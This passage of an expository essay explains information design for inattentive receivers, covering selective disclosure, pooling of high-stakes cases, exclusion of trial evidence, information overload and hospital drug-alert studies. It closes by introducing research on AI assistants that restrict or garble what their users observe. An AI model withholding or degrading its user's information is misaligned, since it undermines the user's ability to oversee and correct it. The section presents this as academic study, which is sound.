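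She works harder when the lesson contains less because downplaying makes careless sorting less accurate. Under full disclosure, she could put the uncertain statements carelessly on either side, knowing that none of them was the opposite of what she took it for. Now the "uncertain" group contains some true and some false statements. If she divides it carelessly, a few false statements end up among the true ones, and her best answers shrink from ±0.667 to ±0.553.

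| What the student does | Expected loss | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, reads everything | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| Full disclosure, skims | 0.222 | 0.167 | −0.389 |
| Downplaying, reads everything | 0.114 | 0.362 | −0.476 |
| Downplaying, skims | 0.361 | 0.115 | −0.476 |

The policy makes skimming much worse and full reading slightly better, until she is indifferent between them. This model resolves ties in the sender's favor, but a teacher who underestimated κ even slightly would push her into the last row.

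Downplaying does not deceive her, because she knows how often the teacher does it, but she can't tell which "uncertain" statements he has downplayed.

### How much her effort has to count

If the sender gives the student's effort a weight w between 0 and 1, the sender values full disclosure at −0.222 − 0.167w and downplaying at −0.114 − 0.362w. Downplaying reduces the loss by 0.108 but adds 0.195 in effort, so the two are equal when w is 0.108/0.195, or about 55%. At any higher weight, full disclosure is better than this particular downplaying policy.

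A teacher who gave the student's effort a weight of 60% should still withhold something. Suppose he used separating exaggeration at κ = 0.75. The student would lose 0.167 on the exam and spend 0.25 in effort, for a net payoff of −0.417. At any effort weight between about 47% and 67%, this strategy is better than both downplaying and full disclosure. The teacher accepts a smaller improvement in her answers because it takes much less extra work from her.

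Above a weight of 67%, full disclosure is the best policy. A sender with weight w ranks policies as a receiver with attention parameter wκ would. Once wκ reaches 0.5, he would also choose the two answers ±2/3, which the student already gives under full disclosure. For κ between 0.5 and 2, he should therefore withhold nothing when w is above 1/(2κ). This threshold is 67% at κ = 0.75, 50% at κ = 1 and 33% at κ = 1.5. As attention takes more effort, a sender needs less concern for the student's effort to prefer full disclosure.

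### From rare large errors to frequent small ones

Under downplaying, the student either answers exactly right or is wrong by a full point. She is wrong much more often under separating exaggeration, but by less. If the teacher merges the uncertain statements with the false ones, the student answers −1/2 to both and is wrong by half a point on two thirds of the exam. Since the loss is squared, each of these errors has a loss of 0.25, compared with 1 for a full-point error, so the expected loss is 2/3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.167.

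Downplaying does better than this as long as its full-point errors affect less than a sixth of the exam. But as κ rises, the teacher has to downplay more to keep the student reading. He presents 17.1% of the true and false statements as uncertain at κ = 0.75, and 25% at κ = 6/7. That 25% makes up exactly a sixth of the exam, so both policies have an expected loss of 0.167 and he switches to the other one. If he kept downplaying up to κ = 1, he would have to present 37% of the true and false statements as uncertain. The student's loss would rise to 0.244, which is higher than if he disclosed everything.

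Separating exaggeration needs no such adjustment. Between "false or uncertain" and "true", her answer changes by 1.5 and her belief by 1.225, so the test holds for any κ up to 1.5. Downplaying still requires her to tell "uncertain" from both other answers, which is the distinction she finds least worth making. Under exaggeration, she learns to tell uncertain statements from true ones but never has to tell them from false ones.

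Under full disclosure, she could have made the same merger herself, but she chose to divide the uncertain statements evenly between the two sides. This takes less effort because she never has to notice that they are uncertain. The teacher's policy removes that option. Above κ = 1.5, even separating exaggeration takes too much effort for her, so he starts grouping some of the uncertain statements with the true ones. At κ = 1.75, he groups 17% of them with the true statements and 83% with the false ones, and her loss is 0.2. At κ = 2, he divides them evenly.

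Lipnowski and colleagues compare the mechanism to Dezsö Szalay's (2005) result on delegation, which shows that restricting what an agent may do can give her a reason to become better informed. The teacher cannot forbid any answer, but his lesson has a similar effect. A student who reads the downplayed lesson in full answers −1, 0 or 1 and never hedges by answering 2/3. Under separating exaggeration, she never answers 0.

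As a student's κ rises past 6/7, the best lesson switches abruptly from presenting some definite answers as uncertain to presenting every uncertain answer as definite. The loss does not jump at this threshold, so choosing the wrong kind of distortion adds little to the loss when κ is close to 6/7. It adds more when κ is further away, as the figures for κ = 1 show.

The switch also depends on how the teacher measures errors. At κ = 0.75, full disclosure never leaves the student wrong by more than 2/3 of a point, whereas downplaying leaves her wrong by a full point on 11.4% of the exam. Suppose the exam still scored her by squared error, but the teacher cared about the fourth power of her errors, which gives large ones more weight. His expected loss would be 0.074 under full disclosure, 0.114 under downplaying and 0.042 under separating exaggeration. This teacher would therefore already exaggerate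 at κ = 0.75, and downplaying would be worse for him than full disclosure even though it halves the student's squared error.

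## Merging high-stakes cases when messages take effort to decipher

The teacher's student spent her effort finding out whether a statement was true. Sometimes people spend effort on the narrower task of working out what someone else's message says. A manager reading her analyst's report tries to understand what he wrote rather than study the market herself, and she may misread it or skip an important line. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, model this kind of reading and ask what an analyst who shares the manager's aims should write.

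### Paying for the message rather than the state

Suppose the manager approves or rejects projects. If she approves one, she gets its value, which may be a gain or a loss, and if she rejects it, she gets 0. Whether she should approve a project depends only on whether its value is a gain or a loss. The size of that gain or loss, which economists call the stakes, is how much worse off a mistake would leave her.

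As before, the analyst commits to an information policy, and the manager decides how carefully to read before the message arrives. She then forms a perception of the message, which may be wrong, and acts on it. Her attention cost is a price λ multiplied by the mutual information between the message X and her perception M:

I(X; M) = H(X) − average of H(X | M)

H is entropy, so the first term is her uncertainty about the message before she reads it and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is zero if her perception has nothing to do with the message, and it equals H(X) if she never misreads. The calculations below use natural logarithms, so entropy is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and λ is the cost per nat. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), interpret this cost as proportional to the number of questions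 a person expects to need if she learns by asking yes-or-no questions.

The project itself does not appear in the formula. By choosing which messages to send and how often, the analyst determines what the manager has to learn. Bloedel and Segal split her cost into two parts, with S standing for the project's value:

I(X; M) = I(S; M) + I(X; M | S)

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the receiver's attention cost has two parts, one for what she learns about the project and one for the effort she spends on variation in the messages that the project does not explain. Lipnowski and colleagues include only the first part. They consider Bloedel and Segal's cost suited to direct communication and their own suited to working through available data.

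If the analyst always sends the same message about the same kind of project, the second part is zero. Under the entropy measure, it then makes no difference whether the manager spends effort on learning the message or the state. It does matter when the sender randomises, as the teacher did when he presented 17.1% of the true and false statements as uncertain. To read all of his labels correctly, the student would have to take in 1.07 nats, of which about 0.30 would concern the teacher's random choice of which statements to label uncertain rather than the answers themselves.

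### Why a bare recommendation can go unread

When reading takes no effort, a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If the receiver would approve after any of several messages, the sender can replace them all with "approve" and she will still approve. The prosecutor's reports, for example, amounted to "convict" and "acquit". Bloedel and Segal show that this simplification fails when reading takes effort, because the receiver would sometimes ignore the recommendation.

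Matějka and McKay's main theorem describes how she behaves. If a message means that the project is worth x on average, and she approves a share q of all projects, then

probability of approving = q·e^(x/λ) / (q·e^(x/λ) + 1 − q).

The receiver is more likely to approve when the message is favourable and when she approves most projects anyway. With entropy costs, as long as she sometimes approves and sometimes rejects, her probability of approving is never 0 or 1 after any message, so she always makes some mistakes. She may also stop reading altogether. The formulas imply that she approves everything unread if the average of e^(−x/λ) over the messages is 1 or less. Because the exponential grows so fast, one message that reports a very large loss can get her to read when several reports of moderate losses would not.

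The calculations in this section are illustrative. Suppose λ is 1, and 90% of projects gain 2, 8% lose 1 and 2% lose 5. If the analyst reports the exact value, the average of e^(−x/λ) is 3.31, and the manager reads. She catches 78% of the projects that lose 5 but only 6% of those that lose 1. Her expected material payoff is 1.697, compared with 1.62 if she approved everything and 1.8 if she never made a mistake.

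Now suppose he writes only "approve" or "reject". A project marked "reject" loses 1.8 on average, because most of the bad projects are only slightly bad. The average of e^(−x/λ) falls to 0.73, so deciphering the recommendation is no longer worth her effort. She approves everything without reading it, even though the recommendation is always correct and would be easy to follow.

### Which cases to merge

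The analyst's best policy must therefore keep the manager reading and direct her attention to the right cases. When the two share preferences and the manager chooses between two actions, Bloedel and Segal find that the analyst should reveal low-stakes states exactly and pool the intermediate- and high-stakes states. Full disclosure is generally not optimal.

The symmetric case shows why. Suppose a gain of k is exactly as likely as a loss of k, for every k, and the analyst treats gains and losses alike. The manager then approves half of all projects, so q is ½, and the choice formula reduces to the standard logit formula. After a message that means a gain or loss of k, she makes the right choice with probability

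p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k/λ)).

When the project gains k, she approves it with probability p. When it loses k, she approves it by mistake with probability 1 − p. Her average material payoff over the two cases is ½k(2p − 1). Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(k/2λ), we can write u for k/2λ and get

material payoff = λ · u · tanh(u).

Here tanh(u), which rises from 0 towards 1, measures how far her accuracy exceeds that of a coin toss. The second derivative of u·tanh(u) is 2·sech²(u)·(1 − u·tanh(u)), so the curve is convex until u·tanh(u) reaches 1 and concave after that. The change occurs at u ≈ 1.2, or stakes of about 2.4λ, where she is right 92% of the time.

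If the analyst merges two levels of stakes, the manager responds to their average. Where her payoff curve is convex, her payoff at the average is lower than the average of her payoffs, so the analyst should keep the two levels separate. The manager reads more carefully when she knows that more is at stake, which helps most when a mistake would do the most damage. Where the curve is concave, the analyst should merge the levels. The manager is already nearly always right about the largest projects, and knowing how large they are mainly lets her read less carefully about the others.

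This curve depends on the entropy measure. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures of information can produce different choice rules, so the figure of 1.2 may not hold under those measures.

The analyst should start merging well below stakes of 2.4λ, because a moderate project can share a message with much larger ones. Suppose λ is 1 and a project's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −6 and 6. Under the best policy that treats gains and losses alike, the analyst reports the exact value if it is within about 1.05 of zero, and otherwise reports only whether the project gains or loses.

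The same example explains why two summaries of the result appear to contradict each other. The 2021 abstract says that the sender reveals the low-stakes states and pools the intermediate- and high-stakes ones. *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel's summary for general readers, says that the sender reveals "intermediate" states and withholds information about "extreme" ones. Bloedel orders the states from large losses to large gains, so the intermediate ones are near zero, where the manager is almost indifferent and the stakes are lowest. The abstract orders them by distance from zero, so its intermediate states are moderate losses and gains, which the sender pools with the extremes.

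### When merging helps and when it hurts

Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be −6, −2, 2 or 6, and λ is 1. The analyst can report the exact value or only whether it is a gain or a loss. The table compares this case with one in which each value is a quarter as large.

| Project values | Report | Wrong on smaller stakes | Wrong on larger stakes | Material payoff | Attention cost | Net payoff |
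|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 and ±6 | Exact value | 11.9% | 0.25% | 1.873 | 0.502 | 1.372 |
| ±2 and ±6 | Gain or loss | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.928 | 0.603 | 1.325 |
| ±0.5 and ±1.5 | Exact value | 37.8% | 18.2% | 0.269 | 0.124 | 0.145 |
| ±0.5 and ±1.5 | Gain or loss | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0.231 | 0.111 | 0.120 |

A manager who never made a mistake would get 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

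With values of ±2 and ±6, merging cuts the loss from mistakes by more than two fifths. Under exact reporting, almost all of that loss comes from the smaller projects, because the manager knows that little depends on them and reads their messages less carefully. When the analyst leaves out the size, any project might be a large one, so the manager reads every message as though 4 were at stake. She takes in more information from the merged report (0.603 of 0.693 nats) than from the exact one (0.502 of 1.386 nats).

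Merging also makes her about seven times as likely to be wrong about a project worth ±6. The analyst accepts this because such mistakes are still rare and he counts each one as a loss of exactly 6. If he were especially averse to large losses, he might prefer to report the exact values.

The manager would rather have the exact values, since merging lowers her net payoff by 0.047. The analyst would also prefer exact reporting if he put more than about 54% of full weight on her effort.

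With the smaller values, merging lowers both her material payoff and her effort. She misreads so many messages that she should reserve her care for the larger projects, but she can't tell which projects are larger if the analyst leaves out their size.

Dividing all the values by four affects her accuracy in the same way as multiplying λ by four, because only the ratio of stakes to λ enters the choice formula. With values of ±2 and ±6, the analyst should merge completely when λ is below about 1.3. Between about 1.3 and 1.8, he should merge the larger projects with only some of the smaller ones, and above about 1.8 he should report every value exactly. This pattern agrees with Bloedel and Segal's finding that disclosure tends to be more informative when attention takes more effort.

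Once attention took the student little enough effort, the teacher had no mistakes left to prevent. The manager always makes some mistakes, so in this example merging helps at every λ below 1.3. But the benefit shrinks as her mistakes become rarer. When λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain drops from 0.055 to 0.017.

### An executive summary or all the details

Bloedel and Segal introduce their model by asking whether to give the boss all the details or an executive summary. They offer the intuition that the details leave her with the most options and can attract her attention, whereas a direct recommendation is easier to process. We can compare the two by adding a third project size to the example, so that values of ±0.5, ±2 and ±6 are all equally likely. If the boss never made a mistake, she would get 1.417 on average.

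| What the analyst reports | Material payoff | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value of every project | 1.269 | 0.345 | 0.925 |
| The exact value of the ±0.5 projects, and "approve" or "reject" for the rest | 1.306 | 0.412 | 0.894 |
| Only "approve" or "reject" | 1.259 | 0.479 | 0.781 |

The boss pays the most attention to the bare recommendation but makes the worst decisions with it. She cannot tell close calls from projects worth ±6, so she reads about both with equal care. She gets 94% of the close calls right, up from 62% under exact reporting, but this is worth little, and her error rate on the largest projects rises from 0.25% to 5.6%.

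The middle policy is the best of those that treat gains and losses alike. The analyst separates the close calls from the other cases, and the boss gives the close calls little attention, so she can be right about the other cases 98% of the time. As Bloedel summarizes it, the sender gives a definitive recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the receiver learn for herself.

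In this model, "details" refers only to how precisely the analyst reports the project's value. His recommendation is always right, and the boss has no knowledge of her own to check it against and no later use for his reasons. If she had either, that could justify writing ten pages on a major investment and one line on a minor one, the reverse of the pattern in this model.

A message's length does not matter by itself, since the receiver spends effort only on what she takes in. Ten pages that opened with "reject" would leave her no worse off than the single word, provided she could skip the rest without effort. If the rest gave the size of the loss, however, the message would again distinguish the cases the analyst had merged.

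When there are no close calls, a pure recommendation can be the best report. With values of ±2 and ±6, the messages "gain" and "loss" amount to "approve" and "reject", and no policy that treats gains and losses alike does better.

### When wording matters

Mutual information depends only on how often each message occurs with each perception. Telling "approve" from "reject" therefore takes the manager the same effort whether the analyst prints them in green and red or both in the same grey. The effort also doesn't depend on how similar the messages are, so telling "gains 2" from "loses 2" is as easy as telling "gains 6" from "loses 6".

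Real readers find some messages easier to tell apart than others. Bloedel and Segal find that when attention costs reflect this, the sender's "language" matters too. Bloedel gives the example of an online retailer that changes only the colour or font of a product description, which can change how the consumer pays attention to it. Depending on the form of the attention cost, the sender may want to make his language simpler or more complicated.

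With values of ±2 and ±6, simpler language helps the manager more than merging does. Suppose the analyst keeps reporting exact values but writes clearly enough that λ falls from 1 to 0.5. The manager's material payoff rises from 1.873 to 1.982, and her attention cost falls from 0.502 to 0.324, so her net payoff rises from 1.372 to 1.658. Merging also improves her decisions, but by less, and it lowers her net payoff.

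A benevolent sender might still want to complicate part of a report. The analyst could state on the first page whether a project gains or loses and bury the amount in an appendix. If the amount is hard enough to find, the manager will read the report as though the analyst had left it out, which has much the same effect as merging. This would not work if the manager's effort were measured by mutual information, because rearranging the pages would not make the amount harder to learn.

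Laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect wording to matter. Dean and Neligh's participants did not behave as entropy-based costs predict, which casts doubt on the assumption that makes wording irrelevant as a description of people. A sender who is not benevolent can also use presentation to his advantage. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a firm that sets how much effort a rationally inattentive consumer needs to process its product information. In the model, the firm may encourage her to learn only part of it, which sustains sales but leads her into mistakes.

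## When every item offered takes attention

The staff of Simon's foreign office may be unable to tell an important dispatch from a trivial one without reading both. The models so far leave out this problem because, in them, receivers can pick out the parts they want without first reading the rest. People who complain of information overload usually have this problem in mind. A reader has to look at an item to learn whether it is useful, so every useless item she opens leaves her less attention for the useful ones.

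### Five dispatches out of twenty

Twenty dispatches arrive in identical envelopes, one of them is critical, and an official has time to read five. She reads the critical one with probability 5/20, or 25%. Now suppose a clerk removes twelve dispatches and passes on eight. If he keeps the critical one with probability r, she reads it with probability

r × 5/8 = 0.625r,

which is more than 25% whenever r exceeds 0.4.

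A clerk who threw away twelve dispatches at random would keep the critical one with probability 8/20, also 0.4. So if she can read no more than eight dispatches, the filter helps whenever it does better than chance, regardless of how many she reads. If she has time for ten, she reads everything the clerk passes on, and he needs an r above 0.5, while if she has time for all twenty, he can only do harm.

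The gain is larger when she has to combine items. If two dispatches make sense only together, she reads both 5% of the time when given the full pile, but 36% of the time when given a pile of eight that contains them.

A fixed capacity gives the sender a reason to withhold items here, unlike in Bloedel and Segal's model, because the official has to read a dispatch to learn that it is worthless. She reads five dispatches with or without the clerk, so filtering doesn't change her effort, and a better decision raises her net payoff as much as her material payoff. A sender who gave her effort full weight would therefore still filter, which he would never do in the models of Lipnowski and colleagues.

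### Sorting instead of deleting

The clerk could also leave all twenty dispatches in the pile and put the most important on top. If his ordering is perfect, the official reads the critical dispatch every time, and deleting dispatches can't improve on that. Even when his judgment is poor, sorting does at least as well as deleting. Suppose the critical dispatch is among his top three 40% of the time, his top five 60% of the time, and his top eight 75% of the time. The table shows how often she reads it.

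| Dispatches she reads | All 20, unsorted | His top 8, shuffled | His top 5, shuffled | All 20, in his order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 25% | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% | 60% | 100% |

Deleting dispatches works as well as sorting them only when the clerk guesses exactly how much she will read. If he guesses too high, he leaves clutter in her pile, and if he guesses too low, he throws away dispatches she had time for.

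This comparison assumes that she starts at the top and that the rest of the pile does not distract her. An official who ignored the order and pulled out five dispatches at random would find the critical one 25% of the time in the sorted pile and 47% of the time in the pile of eight. The comparison also assumes that she wants to read whatever matters most, but some readers would rather read whatever is easiest.

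### Why a judge might exclude good evidence

In common-law courts, a judge may keep relevant evidence from the jury. The US Federal Rules of Evidence allow this when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. The usual justification is that jurors overreact to certain kinds of evidence. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) offers another, which holds even if jurors reason perfectly, as long as they find evidence tiring to study. In its model, the judge wants an accurate verdict and treats the jurors' effort as negligible by comparison.

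In the main example, a juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Before hearing any evidence, she thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She loses 100 if her verdict is wrong. An easy piece of evidence takes 5 units of effort and shows whether the speed was below 20. A difficult piece takes 35 and shows whether it was between 10 and 50.

| The juror studies | Wrong verdicts | Effort | Her net payoff |
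|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| The easy evidence | 30% | 5 | −35 |
| The difficult evidence | 10% | 35 | −45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | −40 |

If the judge admits everything, she studies only the easy evidence. If he excludes the easy evidence, she studies the difficult evidence rather than nothing. Wrong verdicts then fall from 30% to 10%, but her net payoff also falls, from −35 to −45.

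The easy evidence harms the receiver by making the difficult evidence less worth studying. On its own, the difficult evidence reduces her expected loss by 40, which justifies the 35 units of effort it takes to study. Once she has studied the easy evidence, the difficult evidence would reduce her expected loss by only 30, so she doesn't study it.

Excluding the easy evidence therefore reduces wrong verdicts here only if the difficult evidence takes between 30 and 40 units of effort. Below 30, she would have studied both pieces, and excluding the easy one would raise wrong verdicts from 0 to 10%. Above 40, she would study nothing without the easy evidence, and wrong verdicts would rise from 30% to 50%. Lester and colleagues assume that the judge knows how much effort each piece takes. A judge who knew this would still admit everything if he gave her effort more than two thirds of its full weight.

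Sorting would not help in this courtroom, because the juror already knows how informative each piece of evidence is. She picks the easy piece because it takes less effort. Clearer explanation could do better than either remedy. If an expert witness cut the effort of studying the difficult evidence from 35 to 25, the juror would study both pieces, never reach a wrong verdict, and have a net payoff of −30. Lester and colleagues cite an experiment by Bourgeois and others in which jurors used complex evidence more when someone explained it in non-technical terms.

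### When exclusion cannot help

Whether exclusion can work depends on how each piece of evidence affects the value of the others. Lester and colleagues call two pieces substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with a toll record and a parking ticket that both place a suspect in New York. Two pieces are complements if each makes the other more valuable. Their example is a trial over whether an American belongs to the Yakuza, the Japanese mafia, whose members sometimes cut off a little finger as a penance. Japanese ancestry or a missing finger alone proves almost nothing, but together they are some evidence of membership.

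They prove that exclusion cannot improve the verdict if all the evidence is complementary and studying one piece never makes another more tiring. Let V be the value of the verdict, C the juror's effort, and f = V − C. Suppose she would study the set s\* if the judge admitted everything and the set ŝ if he excluded something. Complementarity implies

f(ŝ ∪ s\*) − f(s\*) ≥ f(ŝ) − f(ŝ ∩ s\*) ≥ 0.

The last step holds because she chose ŝ when she could have chosen the smaller set ŝ ∩ s\*. So with everything admitted, adding ŝ to what she already studies would leave her no worse off. If she breaks ties in favour of more information, s\* already contains ŝ, so excluding items cannot lead her to learn anything new.

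Trials rarely satisfy this condition. Each side's evidence may form a story, but the two stories compete. Lester and colleagues show that a judge may then do best to exclude part of one. They suggest that this is why such exclusions are typical of adversarial systems and rare in continental Europe, where a judge gathers the evidence.

Better evidence can lead to worse verdicts. Suppose the easy evidence shows only whether the car was going slower than 10. The juror learns so little from this that the difficult evidence is still worth 40 to her, so she studies both and is always right. If the easy evidence also shows whether the speed was between 10 and 20, she studies nothing else and is wrong 30% of the time. The judge should then exclude the easy evidence, though the juror will still be wrong 10% of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge may need to exclude more evidence when the jury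 is able than when it is weak. Lester and colleagues conclude that no general rule could specify what to exclude, and that judges need wide discretion.

They cite many psychological studies to support the assumption that effort is costly, but they do not test whether excluding evidence makes real verdicts more accurate. Economics also offers a rival explanation for excluding evidence, which does not require jurors to find evidence tiring. According to *Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation*, some exclusions make sense because verifiable evidence can mislead a court when the litigant who presents it knows much more than the evidence shows at face value.

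### Who fills the pile

Twenty dispatches is an arbitrary number. Where many parties compete for a reader's attention, the number of items she receives depends on how easily they can send more. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models a consumer who can study only a couple of offers in depth. Each offer comes from a seller who gains if the consumer accepts it. Before she decides which offers to study, sellers can send her short, truthful messages about them. Sending a message uses some of the seller's resources, and checking it uses some of the consumer's.

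When messages are expensive to send, only sellers with good offers send them, and the receiver can pick one without checking. As messages get cheaper, she first gains from the wider choice. Then sellers with poor offers start sending messages too, and she has to check. Eventually good offers become so rare that she gives up checking and picks at random. Persson calls this information overload, where the receiver gets more messages, processes fewer, and ends up worse off.

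A simplified version shows when she gives up. Suppose there are many offers and she needs only one. A good offer is worth 100, a poor one is worth nothing, and checking each offer takes attention worth 16.

| Share of good offers | What she does | Average number of checks | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Takes any offer | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | Checks until she finds a good one | 2 | 68 |
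| 25% | Checks until she finds a good one | 4 | 36 |
| 10% | Picks at random | 0 | 10 |

Checking offers is worthwhile for the receiver only when between 20% and 80% of them are good. Below 20%, each extra percentage point of good offers raises her payoff by 1, because it only improves a random pick. Just above 20%, each extra point raises her payoff by about 4, because it shortens every search. A filter that leaves the share of good offers just below 20% therefore provides little of the benefit it could.

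No seller in Persson's model intends this result. Each one ignores how his message makes the others harder to find, much as a driver ignores how he adds to a traffic jam. If one expert controlled all the offers, he would send messages about only as many good ones as the consumer could study. Persson concludes that such a consumer may want to limit access to her attention, even though this leaves her with fewer choices. As in the example of the official's clerk, she is better off by her own judgment.

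### Flooding and splitting

A single seller can also create overload on purpose. In the second half of the paper, a consumer is already inclined to buy, so anything she learns can only put her off. If the law requires the seller to disclose an unwelcome detail, he complies and surrounds it with irrelevant ones. When extra details cost him almost nothing, the law leaves her no better informed. Persson quotes a newspaper report that the ten largest US banks' disclosure statements for checking accounts had a median length of 111 pages. A customer who read five random pages of a 111-page statement would have less than a 5% chance of seeing a fee mentioned on only one page.

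Removing the irrelevant pages would solve that problem, and so would a rule about format. Persson shows how a seller can get around both by changing the product. A landlord can replace one monthly rent with separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in. Every charge is relevant, so a filter that deleted some of them would make matters worse. But a tenant who has time to study only two of ten charges learns little about the total. Persson thinks regulators may have to control the design of the product. A benevolent sender who knew all the charges could also add them up, which would merge information rather than remove it.

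These sellers do not share the consumer's aims, but shared aims would not guarantee clear messages. Explaining takes effort too, and Persson notes in the 2013 version of the paper that communication that depends on effort from both sides can suffer even when their preferences are identical.

### Shoppers and savers

Persson's evidence from practice is mostly anecdotal, but the paper also reviews experiments. In the 1970s, Jacoby and colleagues gave shoppers descriptions of competing brands and varied both the number of brands and the amount of information about each. At high loads, the shoppers became worse at picking the best product. In a companion study, shoppers spent less time on the information once the load passed a certain point, as Persson's model predicts. The drop in correct choices may partly reflect a harder task rather than fatigue, since a shopper who guesses is right one time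 in four with four brands and one time in sixteen with sixteen.

Retirement plans show how people make these choices in practice. When Sweden invited savers to choose up to five funds from a list of 456, a third made no choice and went into a default fund. Among those who chose, more of the contributions went to funds that were better represented in the catalogue. In the United States, Beshears and colleagues found that more employees enrolled in a savings plan when the plan offered them a yes-or-no choice instead of a decision with several parts. This simplified the decision without withholding information about the funds. As Persson reports them, none of these results shows that savers ended up in better funds.

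### Drug-interaction alerts

Hospitals face the official's problem every day. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software displays a warning if the drug and another the patient takes are on a list of known interactions. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* summarises literature showing that prescribers override up to 90% of these warnings. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that doctors see so many unimportant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them.

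*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over the year from February 2004. Both used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently by severity. Prescribers there complied with 29% of 31,876 alerts, compared with 10% of 39,474 at the other hospital.

For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the 100% does not measure attention, because the sorted system blocked those orders outright. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and their rates were again 29% and 10%. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide that appears to use the same data, suggests that the sorted hospital did better partly because fewer of its alerts interrupted the prescriber. Sorting therefore changed how prescribers saw the alerts,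 not which interactions the software detected. The study had no before-and-after comparison, so other differences between the hospitals could also explain part of the gap.

In January 2014, another hospital, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, switched off every drug interaction alert below the "severe" level. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after, each with more than 240,000 medication orders. The share of orders that produced an alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders that did produce one, the share that prescribers cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

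The details are less encouraging. To see which alert a prescriber was responding to, the study looked separately at orders that triggered only one.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but prescribers may not have read them more carefully. If they had always accepted about 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced roughly the same figures. According to the study, the two levels could not be separated in the earlier period.

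Duplicate and allergy alerts are more informative, because the hospital did not change the rules for them. If having fewer interaction alerts had freed prescribers' attention, they should have accepted a larger share of them, but they accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a smaller share of allergy alerts. The study also cites two earlier attempts to reduce alerts, neither of which changed acceptance rates, and two other studies that found no link between the number of alerts and the share accepted.

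One possible reason is that the hospital removed too few alerts. One order in six still triggered an alert, most of the remaining single alerts concerned duplicates, and prescribers could dismiss everything on the screen with one click. If few of the remaining alerts deserved attention, prescribers may still have been in the situation described in the bottom row of the table of offers, where a moderately better mix does not make checking worthwhile.

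### What acceptance rates miss

A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are making bad decisions. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven needed action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the clinicians were already dealing with the interaction or it was irrelevant to the patient. A doctor could therefore override ten of every eleven alerts without making a mistake. At a large teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

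A well-targeted filter could also remove many of that hospital's alerts. Almost half of all the alerts came from a single combination of two types of drug that prevent blood clots. According to the study, false alarms occurred because the software searched too wide a time window and ignored facts about the individual patient, such as heart measurements.

Neither the two-hospital comparison nor the Baltimore study measured harm to patients, so neither can show that sorting or deleting alerts led to better treatment. In Baltimore, prescribers had acted on an estimated 220 of the individual alerts that the hospital later switched off, and nobody knows how many of those decisions mattered.

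Both methods depend on whether someone can recognise a critical alert in advance. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus on how many levels of severity there should be or what to call them. The companies that compile the lists also lack information about individual patients, so they rate each interaction for a generic case.

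The official's clerk had to beat chance, which means critical items must make up a larger share of what he keeps than of the original pile. Some plausible filters fail this test. The Baltimore study cites research on alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, which found that limiting the alerts to the drugs that most clearly have this effect would have missed more than half of the patients at risk, and the remaining alerts would have been no more likely to be right.

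## Assistants that restrict what an error-prone user observes

Reading takes attention for the patient, the manager and the official, but a person who takes everything in without effort can still choose badly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) examines whether an AI assistant that shares its user's goals would ever have reason to restrict what the user sees. It identifies three such reasons, only one of which depends on the user making mistakes.

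### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a user and an AI assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the user knows what earns that reward, so the assistant has to learn it from the user's actions. Earlier analyses assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. In a partially observable assistance game, each player receives its own observations, and the assistant's actions can change what the user observes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given everything a player has seen and done. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns a higher expected reward.

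The assistant resembles the benevolent sender, but the user may also know things that the assistant does not. The game has no attention cost, so the user's material payoff and net payoff are the same.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the user a strictly more informative observation. "More informative" is meant in Blackwell's sense, so the interfering action shows the user a garbling of what she could have seen. Because the two actions must be otherwise equal, the definition excludes cases where the assistant gives up some of the user's information to achieve something else.

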